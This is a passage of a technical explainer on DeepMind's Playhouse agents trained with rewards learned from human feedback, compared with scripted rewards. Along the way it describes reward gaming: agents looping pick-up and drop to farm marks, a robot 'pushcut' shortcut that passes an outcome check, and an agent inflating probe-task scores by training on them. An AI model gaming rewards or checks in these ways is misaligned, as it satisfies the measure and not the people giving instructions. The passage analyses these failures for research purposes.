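The reward model is built much like the agent, with one extra output for the utility. It starts from the weights of a trained behavioural-cloning agent, so it can already distinguish a duck from a shelf to some extent before it is trained on any marks.

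The team trained the reward model on three losses with equal weight. The first was the IBT loss. The second was behavioural cloning, which trained the model to predict what human solvers did next. The third was a matching task in which the model had to predict whether an image and a piece of text came from the same episode. Mismatched examples paired images from one recording with words from another. The two extra tasks improved the reward model, probably in part because they use every step of a recording, including the large majority with no mark nearby, and both require the network to connect the instruction with what is on the screen.

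The team also made artificial examples of bad behaviour. With a probability of 0.33 for each episode, it replaced either the setter's instruction or something the solver had said with the equivalent from another episode. A solver that competently carries a tissue roll to the bath is making a mistake if the instruction was to count the bananas. Without such examples, a network might learn that picking things up is generally good, because solvers in the recordings often pick up what the setter asked for. Two setters may happen to ask for the same thing, but the team reckoned that the swap almost always made the behaviour inconsistent with the instruction.

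The resulting scores looked sensible on recordings that the team had held back from training. When a setter asked for a row of yellow fruit, the reward rose as the agent picked up a yellow fruit and fell when it grabbed a red one. In another recording, the team replaced the agent's correct answers with wrong ones, and the reward turned negative, though less so for plausible wrong answers than for nonsense. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often the model was right.

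A reward model can also seem more accurate than it is by learning that later moments tend to be better. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, tested 27 evaluators on videos of real robots and found that their step-by-step scores followed the course of an attempt more closely than the actual state of the task. DeepMind's model was not among them, but scoring later moments higher would satisfy every pair of moments with a positive mark between them. Negative marks, swapped instructions and the penalty on changes during unmarked intervals all discourage this shortcut.

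### What the agent maximises

At each step, the agent's reward is the change in utility:

$$r_t = U_{t+1} - U_t$$

In the earlier example, an agent that picks up the duck gets a reward of $1.4 - 0.2 = 1.2$. Using the difference in utility makes sense because the IBT loss does not determine the absolute level of the utility. Adding 100 to every utility would leave both the loss and the rewards unchanged.

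The IBT loss is also connected to the older method. The rewards between two moments add up to $u_2 - u_1$, so $\sigma(u_2 - u_1)$ is the Bradley-Terry probability of preferring that stretch of behaviour to one with a total reward of zero. A positive mark effectively means that the solver's behaviour was better than no change.

Without discounting, the rewards over an episode of $T$ steps cancel out except at the ends:

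$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} (U_{t+1} - U_t) = U_T - U_0$$

The team gave this total as the quantity it wanted to optimise. In training, however, the discount factor of $g = 0.96$ stops the terms from cancelling completely. Each intermediate utility $U_t$ appears once with a plus sign and weight $g^{t-1}$, and once with a minus sign and weight $g^t$. Collecting the terms gives

$$G = -U_0 + g^{T-1} U_T + (1-g)\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} g^{t-1} U_t$$

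*Robo-Dopamine* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives this formula for robots whose reward is the change in estimated progress. DeepMind's paper does not include the formula, so what follows about the Playhouse is an inference from that paper's reward and discount factor.

The weights on $U_1$ to $U_T$ add up to 1, so the return is a weighted average of the utilities the agent passes through, minus the utility it started with. Early utilities have the most weight, so reaching a good state sooner gives a higher return. If the agent raises the utility by 1 and keeps it there, the return is 0.66 when the rise comes after ten steps and 0.44 when it comes after twenty.

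At 3.75 steps per second, half of the total weight falls on the first four and a half seconds. Human pairs spent an average of 39 seconds on each instruction, and a reward 39 seconds away is discounted to about a quarter of one per cent of its full value. If raters had marked only completed tasks, an agent at the start of a typical task would have had almost no incentive to begin. The marks for intermediate progress make such a short horizon workable.

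The short horizon becomes a problem when the agent has to make things look worse before they get better. Suppose it is holding the duck in the living room and can reach the bedroom only through the pantry. The marking instructions list wandering into the wrong room as a mistake, and some raters may apply this to the pantry. Say the utility is 0.8 in the living room, 0.3 in the pantry and 1.0 in the bedroom. Entering the pantry lowers utility by 0.5 immediately, and reaching the bedroom raises it by 0.7 after $k$ steps, so the trip is worthwhile only if $0.7 \times 0.96^k > 0.5$. That holds for up to eight steps, or about two seconds. If crossing the pantry takes longer, the agent does better by staying in the living room.

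DeepMind's team warned in general terms that this short-sightedness may lead an agent to avoid an action that raters have often marked as a regression, even when the goal can't be reached any other way. The obvious remedy is to collect judgements of longer stretches of behaviour, but the agent would then get feedback less often.

Tan and colleagues saw a similar failure on real robots. Their full system combines potential-based shaping with a separate reward for completing the task. When they removed this form of shaping, average success on three tasks fell from 85.0% to 41.3%, and the robots stalled in states that scored well.

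The Playhouse agent could not have adopted their formula as it was, because the agent had no separate reward for success. With potential-based differences alone, the return over a long episode is close to $-U_0$ whatever the agent does, so the agent has nothing to learn from. Nie and colleagues also add potential-based differences to a task reward. Other researchers still use the plain change in progress as the reward, as in *Recurrent Reasoning with Vision-Language Models for Estimating Long-Horizon Embodied Task Progress* (2026).

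### Picking up and dropping the same object

A simpler design would give the agent a reward of 1 for every predicted positive mark and −1 for every negative one. According to *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), treating people's feedback directly as reward has often led agents into loops that repeatedly earn reward. One explanation is that people use feedback to comment on behaviour rather than to assign it a value.

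The formula for the return shows why utility differences help. A weighted average can't exceed the largest value in it, so if the same situation always has the same utility, no loop can have a higher return than going to its best state and staying there. Suppose picking up the duck raises the utility by 1, dropping it lowers the utility by 1, and a looping agent alternates between the two every four steps, about once a second. The table gives the discounted returns over a long episode, counted from the first pick-up.

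| Behaviour | Utility differences | Raw marks, raters catch every drop | Raw marks, raters miss 30% of drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the duck and hold it | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pick it up and drop it repeatedly | 0.54 | 0.54 | 1.46 |

With raw marks, the loop becomes the better choice once raters miss more than about 15% of drops. Raters could plausibly miss drops more often than pick-ups, because a pick-up is a deliberate action they are looking for, while a drop can happen off-screen or while they are scanning quickly.

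The IBT reward is safe from the loop only if the utilities repeat, which the loss does not guarantee. The network reads the whole history, so it can give the second pick-up a higher utility than the first. The algorithm skips this pair if the rater marked the drop, because the interval between the pick-ups then contains both positive and negative marks. But if the rater missed the drop, the interval contains only the positive mark for the second pick-up, and training pushes the second utility above the first. Episodes in which raters marked the drop would counteract this, but an agent that found a rising utility could gain a little on every cycle. *Event2Reward* keeps progress estimates between 0 and 1, which limits such gains.

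DeepMind's team did try something close to using raw marks as the reward. Instead of a utility, its autoregressive reward model predicted a positive mark, a negative mark or no mark for each time step. Each prediction also took the previous mark into account, which made the model autoregressive. During reinforcement learning, the model drew a mark at random from its predicted probabilities and gave the agent a reward of 1 for a positive mark, −1 for a negative mark or 0 for no mark.

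In preliminary experiments, agents trained this way beat the cloned agent but did significantly worse than those trained with the IBT model. The paper doesn't establish why, and it doesn't show that the agents fell into loops. Timing may be part of the reason. The autoregressive model has to predict the exact step of each click, and a rater who reacts half a second late moves the label by about two steps. For the IBT model, a late click changes only the pairs that include a moment within that half second. Sampling marks at random also adds noise to a reward that is already rare.

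### Practising against recorded setters

With a trained reward model, the agent can practise without anyone watching, but it still needs a "setter" to give it instructions. Live setters were impractical because reinforcement learning needs too much data and can be unstable, so the team relied mainly on setter replay.

*Imitating Interactive Intelligence* introduced the method to get training started. One agent learned to be both setter and solver, and early in training the instructions it gave as setter were often impossible to carry out, which wasted the solver's practice. The researchers therefore used recorded human setters in half of the solver's practice episodes. They found this helpful but not essential, and noted that it would be impractical on a real robot.

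Replay rules out real conversation and also fixes the timing of the instructions. In the original session, the setter waited for the solver to finish before asking for something else. The replayed setter makes each request at its recorded time, so an agent slower than the recorded solver may hear the next request before it has finished the current one.

The team also tried setters that can react, by cloning the human setters' behaviour and making the resulting agent a fixed part of the environment. Solvers that practised with this cloned setter did as well as the others in live sessions and on easier test scenarios, but worse on scenarios that people had designed to be challenging. The cloned setter may have asked for fewer difficult things than people did.

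### One update of the policy

The final agent starts as a copy of the cloned agent and continues to learn from human recordings while it practises. The team used the training system from Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *IMPALA*, which divides the work between many actors, which generate experience, and a learner, which updates the network. Some actors feed in recordings of human pairs, and others run setter replay. Each kind supplies 96 sequences of 50 time steps per update, and 50 steps last about 13 seconds. The learner minimises a weighted sum of losses:

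$$L = L^{\text{BC}}_{\text{move}} + 5\,L^{\text{BC}}_{\text{lang}} + L^{\text{match}} + 0.5\,L^{\text{RL}}_{\text{move}} + 0.1\,L^{\text{RL}}_{\text{lang}} + L^{\text{value}} + 0.001\,L^{\text{KL}}_{\text{lang}}$$

The first two terms are for behavioural cloning of movement and language, and the third is for the image-and-text matching task. The two RL terms use the reward from human feedback. The value term trains an extra output of the agent to estimate the expected return, which the update subtracts.

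For an action $a_t$, the reinforcement learning part changes the policy's parameters in the direction

$$\rho_t \, \nabla \ln \pi(a_t \mid x_t)\,\big(r_t + g\,v_{t+1} - V(x_t)\big)$$

where $V(x_t)$ is the return the agent expected before acting and $v_{t+1}$ is an estimate of the return still to come. Suppose the agent expected 0.5, picks up the duck for a reward of 1.2, and can now expect a further 0.3. The bracket is $1.2 + 0.96 \times 0.3 - 0.5 \approx 0.99$, so the update makes the grasp more likely in similar situations. If the agent picks up a plate instead, the utility might fall by 0.8, with 0.4 still to come. The bracket is then about −0.92, and the update makes that grasp less likely.

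The factor $\rho_t$ corrects for delay, since an actor may be running a policy several updates old when the learner receives its experience. If the old policy chose an action with probability 0.2 and the current one would choose it with probability 0.1, the learner gives the experience half weight. Capping this factor stops a few unusual actions from dominating the update.

Continued cloning pushes the agent to keep behaving like a person even where the reward model's scores are wrong. Its weight is twice that of reinforcement learning for movement and fifty times that for language, but the losses have different scales, so the weights alone don't show how strongly each term affects the policy. The last term penalises the policy for moving away from the original cloned agent. The team found that only the part of the policy that decides when to speak needed this penalty.

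## The Playhouse experiment that compared the two signals

In November 2022, DeepMind's team published a comparison of Playhouse agents trained with human feedback and with scripted rewards. A year earlier, in *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning*, the team had reported that correcting its scripted check for the counting task could change an agent's score by up to 30%. It warned that flaws of this kind in a reward would make agents "less robust and less natural".

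### The four agents

*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compares four agents:

- The cloned agent has 71 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in its network. It learned only from recordings of human pairs, so nobody judged its own behaviour during training.
- The larger cloned agent learned in the same way but has 165 million parameters.
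- The human-feedback agent is the 71-million-parameter cloned agent after further training on replayed human requests, with rewards from the IBT model.
- The scripted agent practised on the six probe tasks, and the hard-coded check for each task decided its reward.

The larger cloned agent tests whether a bigger network could have produced the same gains without reinforcement learning, but not whether more data could have. The human-feedback agent benefited from five million marks that neither cloned agent used, as well as from its own practice.

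The paper describes the scripted agent only briefly and lists no separate training settings for it.

### Results on the probe tasks

As expected, the scripted agent did well on the probe tasks, since it had trained on them. The human-feedback agent had never received a scripted reward, yet it beat both cloned agents on all six tasks.

The clearest case is "Position", in which the agent has to put one object next to another. The cloned agent stopped improving after about 700,000 updates. From that point, further cloning brought no improvement, while combining cloning with reinforcement learning on the human-feedback reward led to about twice the success rate, so the gain didn't come simply from longer training. The improvement also carried over to the programmers' wording and definition of success, although the raters had marked attempts at requests that people typed.

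The team also checked whether the human-feedback agent had memorised the episodes it replayed. The reward model gave it similar totals on episodes it had not practised on, so memorisation is unlikely. This check can't show that people would agree with the totals, because the same reward model produced both sets of scores.

### The Standardised Test Suite

Six templates cover very little of what people ask for in the Playhouse, and live testing is slow. In *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents*, the team used about 2,200 five-minute sessions per agent, or over 180 hours of play. That study introduced the Standardised Test Suite (STS) as a cheaper alternative, which took less than a sixth as many human hours. It works as follows:

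1. The team picks a moment in a recorded interaction, such as the point at which the setter has just given an instruction.
2. The simulator rebuilds the house and replays the recording up to that moment. The agent receives everything the original solver saw and heard, and the simulator forces it to take the same actions.
3. The agent takes over and acts freely for a fixed time, while the setter does nothing.
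4. People watch a video of the result and mark the first success or failure.

Agents choose their actions partly at random, so each one attempts every scenario ten times. An agent's score is the share of these attempts that the raters pass.

For the 2022 comparison, the team randomly selected 162 scenarios from sessions in which it had told people to challenge the agent. Each agent made 1,620 attempts at them. The requests include "Build tower with tissue rolls", "Hit the vehicle with the animal" and "Eat two fruits which are in pantry room", although the avatars cannot eat.

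Raters passed the human-feedback agent significantly more often than the cloned agent, and more often than the larger cloned agent. The human-feedback agent also needed less time to succeed. The scripted agent scored poorly. The team wrote that this was "presumably" because it could not generalise to the variety of human requests.

The published list of instructions makes this explanation plausible. By a rough count, only about 30 of the 162 scenarios involve one of the six tasks the scripted agent had practised, and just one of those involves putting one object next to another. Another 38 involve arranging objects, such as in a tower, row or circle, and 11 are questions about where something is. Even instructions for familiar tasks often describe the object in a roundabout way, as in "Lift the red color object which flies in the air in bedroom".

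A separate score for those 30 or so scenarios would have helped distinguish problems with wording from a lack of practice at particular tasks. If the scripted agent could answer "How many bananas are there in the room?" but failed when a person typed "Count bananas in pantry room", that would suggest a problem with wording. If it handled both but could not build a tower, that would suggest a lack of practice at building towers. The paper divides the STS scores only into instruction-following and question-answering, and neither category separates practised tasks from new ones.

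The STS also has weaknesses. Because the setter does nothing after the agent takes over, a sensible question from the agent gets no reply. Seven of the 162 requests are to hand the setter something, which the setter can't take. Raters also make mistakes. On the first version of the suite, people averaged about 73%, though experts came close to 100%. The team reviewed 100 human attempts that raters had failed and blamed the player for 59 of them, including 25 in which the player had not tried. The other 41 resulted from rating mistakes, ambiguous answers or very strict raters, some of whom rejected a row of potted plants lying on their sides. Such errors lower everyone's score, so they affect an agent's absolute score more than its ranking.

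### Live sessions

In the live sessions, people played the setter for five minutes at a time, gave an average of 3.5 instructions per session, and reported whether the agent had succeeded at each one. The human-feedback agent succeeded 89% of the time. The paper describes this as 92% of human performance in some places and 93% in others, and DeepMind's announcement uses 92%. These figures imply that human solvers succeeded about 97% or 96% of the time, respectively.

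The human-feedback agent did significantly better than the cloned agent in these sessions. It also finished faster, especially when the setter asked it to do something rather than answer a question. This is the best evidence in the paper for the human-feedback reward, because the people who made the requests also judged the results. The sessions may understate the agent's lead, since setters tend to give weaker agents easier instructions.

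The paper gives no live result for the scripted agent. It states twice that agents trained with scripted rewards "struggle when interacting with humans", but both times it cites the STS scores, which come from recorded requests and video ratings. The chart of live results covers only people, the human-feedback agent and the cloned agent. It also omits the larger cloned agent, possibly because that agent was too slow. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* reports that the 165-million-parameter agent in that study was too big to run in live sessions.

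A poor STS score doesn't guarantee a poor live score. For example, the agents that practised with a cloned setter did worse than the others on the 162 STS scenarios but not in live sessions.

The scripted agent probably still would not have done well with live setters. The team's cues to setters for sessions with agents covered 25 kinds of request, and only about six resemble the probe tasks. The others include pushing one object with another and comparing the sizes of two objects. But no published measurement shows how far the scripted agent would have fallen behind, or whether it would have done worse than plain cloning.

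### Larger and smaller networks

The team also trained cloned and human-feedback agents with 5, 18, 71 and 165 million parameters, and tested them on the colour and positioning probes and on the STS. The human-feedback agent beat the cloned agent at every size, and the human-feedback agents improved with each increase in size. The human-feedback reward helped more with moving and handling objects than with answering questions.

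The team scaled the reward model along with the agent, so these results can't show how much of the improvement came from each. It did not report results for scripted agents of different sizes, so it is unclear whether a larger network would have generalised better from the six templates or only improved on those templates.

### Why the tests disagree

An agent can do well on the probe tasks and badly on the STS because the two tests measure different things. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* examined how well each of the cheaper tests predicts live ratings. The team ranked a set of agents by their live ratings, ranked them again by each of the other measures, and calculated Spearman's rank correlation between the two orders:

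$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of agents and $d_i$ is the difference between agent $i$'s two ranks, assuming no ties. The result is 1 if the orders are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Suppose live ratings put five agents in the order A, B, C, D, E, and another test puts them in the order B, A, C, E, D. Four agents' ranks differ by one place, so $\rho = 1 - 24/120 = 0.8$.

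| Measure | What it uses | Rank correlation with live ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability | How well the agent predicts recorded human actions | 0.46 |
| Probe tasks | Templated requests and scripted checks | 0.64 |
| STS | Recorded human requests and human raters | 0.81 |

Log probability is essentially what cloning maximises, and it is a poor guide because it gives every moment the same weight.

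Earlier results from the same team fit this explanation. In *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*, agents that had practised by interacting predicted human actions less well than agents trained only on recordings, but human raters judged the agents that had practised more successful. In the 2021 study, training past the point where the agent best predicted unseen recordings always led to higher human ratings.

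Probe tasks do better because they at least measure whether the agent finishes a task. The STS uses human requests and human judges, as live sessions do. Some of its agreement with live ratings is by design, because the team based the original scenarios largely on the cues it gave to live setters.

The correlations are imprecise because the study compared only about 20 agents, judging by the reported p-values. A standard approximation gives 95% confidence intervals of roughly 0.3 to 0.85 for the probe tasks and 0.55 to 0.9 for the STS. The STS is probably the better predictor, but how much better is quite uncertain. Its correlation of 0.81 also comes from the first version of the suite, which had 160 scenarios in 16 categories and deliberately included easy ones. Scores on the 162 harder scenarios may correlate less closely with live ratings.

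Applying the 0.64 correlation to the scripted agent is a bigger problem. The agents in the correlation study were variants of the cloned agent, with different amounts of data, network sizes and designs. They had not trained on the probe tasks, so their probe scores reflected skills learned elsewhere. An agent that does train on the probes can raise its score without getting better at anything else, and the earlier correlation is then weak evidence about that agent. The scripted agent is close to the hypothetical hand-built agent the team had warned about.

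The human-feedback agent's doubled "Position" score is better evidence of general ability than the scripted agent's high scores, because the "Position" task was not part of the human-feedback agent's reward.

### The missing control

The team took the scripted agent's poor STS score as a sign of "the limits of using scripted rewards" when the goal is natural interaction with people. That may be right, but the scripted agent and the human-feedback agent differed in both their judge and their practice instructions. A full comparison would need four agents, and the team trained two of them:

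| | Practice on six templates | Practice on replayed human requests |
|---|---|---|
| A script gives the reward | The scripted agent | Missing |
| A reward model gives the reward | Missing | The human-feedback agent |

The easiest addition would have been an agent that practises the six templates with rewards from the reward model, since the team already had both. If this agent also did poorly on the STS, narrow practice would be enough to explain the scripted agent's result. If it did much better, the scripts themselves would be the likelier cause. The team fitted the reward model to human requests, so it might misjudge some templated ones, although a template request like "Lift a ball" is not unusual for a person to type.

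An agent that practises on human requests with a scripted reward is harder to build, but a partial version looks possible. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* replayed recorded setters and automatically checked whether the first object the agent lifted was the one the human solver had lifted in the original session. This check works for any wording because it doesn't interpret the request. The paper used it only to track progress, but it could also provide a reward for practice on thousands of real requests to fetch or move things. The reward would be crude, since several objects may fit a request and many requests involve no lifting.

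Training on only a few kinds of question could do a lot of damage even if every answer were scored correctly. During reinforcement learning, the scripted agent got only questions whose answer was a colour, a number, or yes or no. It could have earned full rewards while learning to answer every question in one of these ways, which would have left it with no useful reply to "Where is the pink ball?" Continued cloning on human recordings should have worked against this, but how strongly depends on training settings that the paper doesn't give.

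A faulty script would cause different mistakes, and these should appear even on familiar requests. An agent that learned from the positioning check might carry a ball close to the bed and never put it down. Videos of the scripted agent attempting the one "next to" request in the STS, or similar ones, could have helped distinguish the two causes.

An earlier DeepMind experiment shows that an agent trained with template instructions and scripted rewards can still follow instructions in people's own words. In *Human Instruction-Following with Deep Reinforcement Learning via Transfer-Learning from Text*, Hill, Mokrá and colleagues (2020) trained agents in a simulated room to find and lift a named object, and to put one of ten kinds of object on a bed or a tray. The script for the second task gave a reward only if the object was at rest and the agent had let go, conditions that the Playhouse positioning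 check did not require.

The researchers then tested the agents on instructions written by people. For the template "Put a mug on the tray", one person typed "place mug in the basket" and another "Keep the cup in atub". For the finding task, the templates contained 82 different words and the human versions 557. Agents that had learned language only from the templates adapted poorly. Other agents processed their instructions with BERT, a language model pretrained on ordinary text. These agents did much better than chance on the human instructions, and the best of them matched people who attempted the same tasks.

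Every agent in the study by Hill and colleagues learned from scripted rewards and templates, so the large difference between them came from what they knew about language. This weakens any general claim that scripted rewards prevent agents from understanding natural instructions. It doesn't settle the Playhouse case, because people in that study used new wording to ask for tasks the agents had already practised, while the STS also contains many new kinds of task. The Playhouse agents had no language model like BERT, but their cloning data contained hundreds of thousands of instructions that people had typed. Unfamiliar tasks were therefore probably a bigger obstacle for the scripted agent than unfamiliar wording.

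The 2022 results support a fairly strong claim about human feedback and a weaker one about scripts. Adding the human-feedback reward to cloning improved the agent on every test, including live sessions. On the tests that included an agent with a network twice the size, adding the reward produced a larger improvement than the extra size did. Practising six scripted tasks prepared the agent poorly for varied human requests, but the experiment can't show whether the way the scripts defined success was part of the reason.

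Nobody appears to have since published the missing control, a pair of agents that learned the same tasks, one from human feedback and the other from scripted rewards. *SIMA 2*, which included the Playhouse among its training worlds, does not report one.

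## What behaviour each signal produces

Comparing the two signals by success rate alone misses differences in how agents complete a task. Two agents can bring the speaker a cup equally often, even if one carries it carefully and the other slides it along the floor and knocks over a lamp. Whether training favours the careful agent depends on what the reward measures besides whether the cup arrives.

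### Any route that passes the check

An outcome reward depends only on the final result. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2025) used one in *SimpleVLA-RL* to train a VLA model for a simulated two-armed robot. For each of 12 tasks, the model first learned to copy 1,000 demonstrations and then practised in 1,000 simulated scenes. An attempt earned 1 if it completed the task and 0 otherwise.

In one task, the robot had to move a can next to a pot. Every demonstration showed it grasping the can, carrying it and putting it down, but after reinforcement learning the policy pushed the can into place. This behaviour, called "pushcut" (short for push-driven shortcut), also appeared in other tasks that involved placing one object beside another.

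The learning algorithm makes it easy to see why the reward allows this. From each starting scene, the policy makes eight attempts, and the algorithm compares the reward $R_i$ of each attempt with the group's average:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

If two of the eight attempts succeed, each success scores about 1.7, whether it was a push or a grasp, and each failure scores about −0.6. The update then applies each attempt's score to every action in that attempt.

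Even when every success receives the same reward, whether the robot moves the can by pushing or grasping it, training favours the more reliable method. Suppose pushes succeed 60% of the time and grasps 30%. An average push then receives twice as much reward as an average grasp, so the policy shifts towards pushing.

The policy also has to push the can by chance before the reward can reinforce pushing. Li and colleagues made this more likely by making the policy's actions more random during practice. They also dropped the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The Playhouse agent, in contrast, kept training on human recordings throughout, which would have discouraged unusual methods under any reward.

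Success at moving the can rose from 28.1% to 61.2%, and success at placing one object to the right of another rose from 28.7% to 37.5%. It's unclear how much pushing contributed, because the discussion of pushcut doesn't give the share of attempts that used it. Pushing can't be the main reason for the improvement across all tasks, since success at lifting a pot also rose, from 10.1% to 64.1%.

Whether pushcut is an invention, as Li and colleagues present it, depends partly on the instruction. RLinf's *RL with RoboTwin Benchmark*, a documentation page for a reinforcement learning toolkit, has described the can task in two ways. Pushing ignores part of one version, "pick up the can and move it to beside the pot", but completely satisfies the other, "Move a can to beside the pot". A check on the can's final position would accept a push under either wording. These descriptions are for human readers,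 and the benchmark varies the instructions it gives the robot, so the policy may have received either kind.

Even if an instruction's wording allows pushing, the speaker might object. Sliding a sealed can across a bare table is probably fine, but an open can might spill and a heavy one might scratch the table. A useful test is whether the speaker would still be satisfied after watching the robot carry out the instruction. An outcome reward can't account for the spill or the scratch unless a programmer anticipated them.

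### Success alone does not favour a short route

Reinforcement learning may not teach an agent to finish quickly if every success earns the same reward. Suppose all eight attempts in a group succeed, some in 60 steps and others in 120. Every reward is 1, so each reward equals the group average and the group provides no training signal. SimpleVLA-RL discards such groups.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyTrim*, found that a trained VLA model's successful attempts at the same task varied widely in length, so shorter routes were available. One of their training runs rewarded every success equally, which makes it close to a direct test of a success-only reward. On a set of simulated tasks, the average attempt went from 125.0 steps to 127.1, while the success rate stayed at about 99%. The model was already succeeding nearly every time, so it could gain little more reward.

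The team therefore added a bonus for saving steps. For a successful attempt that takes $S$ steps, the bonus is

$$R_{\text{step}} = \frac{\max(0,\, S_{\text{base}} - S)}{S_{\text{base}}},$$

where the budget $S_{\text{base}}$ is about 1.3 times the average length of the starting model's successes. With a budget of 130 steps, an attempt that takes 104 earns an extra 0.2 and one that takes 65 earns an extra 0.5. On another set of tasks, the bonus had these effects:

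| Training | Success | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 97.8% | 108.3 |
| Reward for success and saved steps | 93.7% | 81.7 |
| The same, with a penalty for unusual lengths | 97.5% | 61.6 |

With the bonus alone, the policy learned from lucky short attempts that it could not reliably repeat. The penalty applies to any successful attempt that is much longer or shorter than the others in its group, so a single lucky shortcut earns less. Adding the penalty kept training stable, and the policy ended up faster and more reliable than with the bonus alone.

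In the best case, the full method cut the average from 125.0 steps to 64.3, a 48.6% reduction. The paper's abstract gives the reduction as 51.4%, which is actually the share of steps that remained.

In other studies, behaviour became faster without an explicit bonus for speed. *VLA-RL* (2025) reports that episodes gradually became shorter during successful training. That could happen even if the robot's routes stayed the same, because failed attempts usually run until the time limit, and a better policy fails less often.

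*VLA Model Post-Training via Action-Chunked PPO and Self Behavior Cloning* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that training a small VLA model with a sparse reward on ten simulated tasks cut the average length of its shortest tenth of attempts from 66.6 steps to 42.2. In one task, the model trained with the reward closed a drawer directly, whereas the model that had only copied demonstrations went to find the handle first.

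Two parts of this training favoured speed. The discount factor was 0.99, so if discounting applies at every step, a success after 42 steps is worth 0.66 and one after 67 steps is worth 0.51. The policy also learned to copy its own successes, but only those no longer than the longest expert demonstration. Discounting alone may have been enough to make the policy faster. A version without the copying succeeded at only five of the tasks, but in four of those its shortest attempts were faster than the starting model's.

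### Speed, speech and side effects in the Playhouse

The Playhouse agent trained on human feedback also finished sooner than the cloned agent, although the marking guide had no instruction to reward speed. Discounting probably explains part of this, since earlier rises in utility count for more. A scripted reward with the same discount factor would have the same effect. Negative marks for irrelevant actions may also have discouraged the agent from wandering, and the reward encouraged it to act during the long idle periods it had learned to copy from people. The team did not test these explanations separately.

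*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports significantly larger gains in movement than in speech. Speech could have improved less even if human marks are a good guide to it. The same reward trained both, but cloning had far more weight relative to reinforcement learning for speech than for movement, so speech probably had less freedom to change. The agent also has less to learn from when it speaks, because an answer usually earns one mark, while fetching a duck can earn separate marks for finding it, picking it up and delivering it.

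Raters marked relevant clarifying questions as positive, so the reward model should have learned to reward them. But the recorded setter can't reply during practice, so the agent is rewarded for asking and then has to guess. It gets almost no practice at waiting for an answer and using it. This training could even encourage needless questions, because asking earns a reward whether or not the answer would have helped, although the team doesn't report seeing this.

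Human marks can also cover side effects that a scripted check would miss, such as knocking over other objects. But the team did not publish a count of knocked-over objects, so it's unclear whether the agent became more careful.

### When a necessary step looks like a mistake

DeepMind's team worried that raters would focus on whether the last few seconds went well, because that is easiest to judge. An agent trained on such marks could become short-sighted. In the earlier example, the agent would not cross the pantry because of discounting, but the marks alone can cause the same problem.

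Suppose the setter asks for a ball behind a box, and the solver must lift the box to reach it. The marking guide counts this as progress, but a rater scanning quickly may see only that the solver picked up a box when the setter wanted a ball. If many raters make this mistake, the utility might fall by 1 when the agent lifts the box and rise by only 0.8 over the rest of the task. The agent would then do better to stand still, even without discounting.

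An outcome reward avoids this problem because it is the same whether or not the agent moved the box. It doesn't depend on how the agent reaches the outcome, so a robot can push a can, but it can also take a detour that looks wrong. The drawback is that the agent receives no reward until it completes the whole sequence.

Li and colleagues measured how serious this drawback can be. Without any demonstrations, their model failed every attempt at five tasks, and reinforcement learning left its success rate at zero. On a task of picking up two bottles, reinforcement learning raised the success rate from 1.2% to only 4.3% when the model had first copied 100 demonstrations, and from 29.7% to 68.3% when it had copied 1,000. Ratings of intermediate progress would have given the weaker models something to learn from, but might also have taught them some of the raters' mistakes.

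### Praise as a message

How an agent should learn from praise depends on what people mean by it. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) compare two ways a teacher might use rewards. The teacher might choose rewards as reinforcement, so that a learner who tries to maximize them ends up behaving correctly, or use them to communicate which actions are right.

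In one example, a dog owner wants her dog, Fido, to walk along a garden path to the house, and gives him a biscuit for each step in the right direction. If Fido takes the biscuits as a message, he learns the route. If he just wants biscuits, he does better by walking back and forth along the path forever, because each step back lets him earn another biscuit. The owner could prevent this by rewarding Fido only at the house, or by punishing the backward steps enough to cancel the biscuits.

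A learner that treats feedback as a message tries to work out which policy $\pi^*$ the teacher has in mind. After receiving feedback $f_1, \dots, f_t$ on actions $a_i$ in situations $s_i$, it updates its beliefs using Bayes' rule:

$$P(\pi^* \mid \text{history}) \propto P(\pi^*) \prod_{i=1}^{t} P(f_i \mid s_i, a_i, \pi^*)$$

Suppose Fido is initially 50% sure that it should go left at a fork, and its owner gives it a biscuit after 90% of correct turns and 10% of wrong ones. One biscuit for turning left raises Fido's confidence to 90%, and a second raises it to about 99%. More biscuits make Fido surer of the route but give it no reason to go back and take the turn again.

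Three sets of experiments tested whether people use feedback as reward or as communication, by looking for patterns of feedback that would make a reward-maximising learner repeat the same loop of actions. In the first set, participants gave feedback on individual actions by virtual dogs. In the second, they taught a virtual dog programmed to improve over time. In the third, they taught real learning algorithms, some designed to maximise reward and others to treat feedback as a message. Across all three sets, people strongly tended to use feedback as communication.

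This can make ordinary reinforcement learners hard for people to teach. *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* (2020) describes earlier work in which people failed to teach two standard kinds of reinforcement learner to follow a trail in a nine-square grid.

The Playhouse raters were not teaching a live learner, but their written instructions were to mark each sign of progress as positive, much as a dog owner rewards progress with biscuits. An agent that treated these marks as plain reward could therefore collect more reward by repeatedly undoing and redoing its progress. Utility differences are meant to discourage this loop.

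Two older methods interpret feedback differently and so avoid adding it up as reward. DeepMind's paper classifies TAMER, which Knox and Stone introduced in 2008, as treating feedback as value, which includes an action's expected consequences as well as its immediate result. A TAMER agent learns to predict the feedback a person would give each available action, then chooses the action with the highest prediction. It doesn't add up future feedback because it assumes the person has already taken the future into account. Fido would keep walking towards the house as long as the predicted feedback was higher for a step forward than for a step back.

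COACH, which MacGlashan and colleagues introduced in 2017, treats feedback as advantage, meaning how much better or worse an action is than the agent's usual behaviour in that situation. The update multiplies the feedback $f_t$ by the direction that makes the action more likely:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

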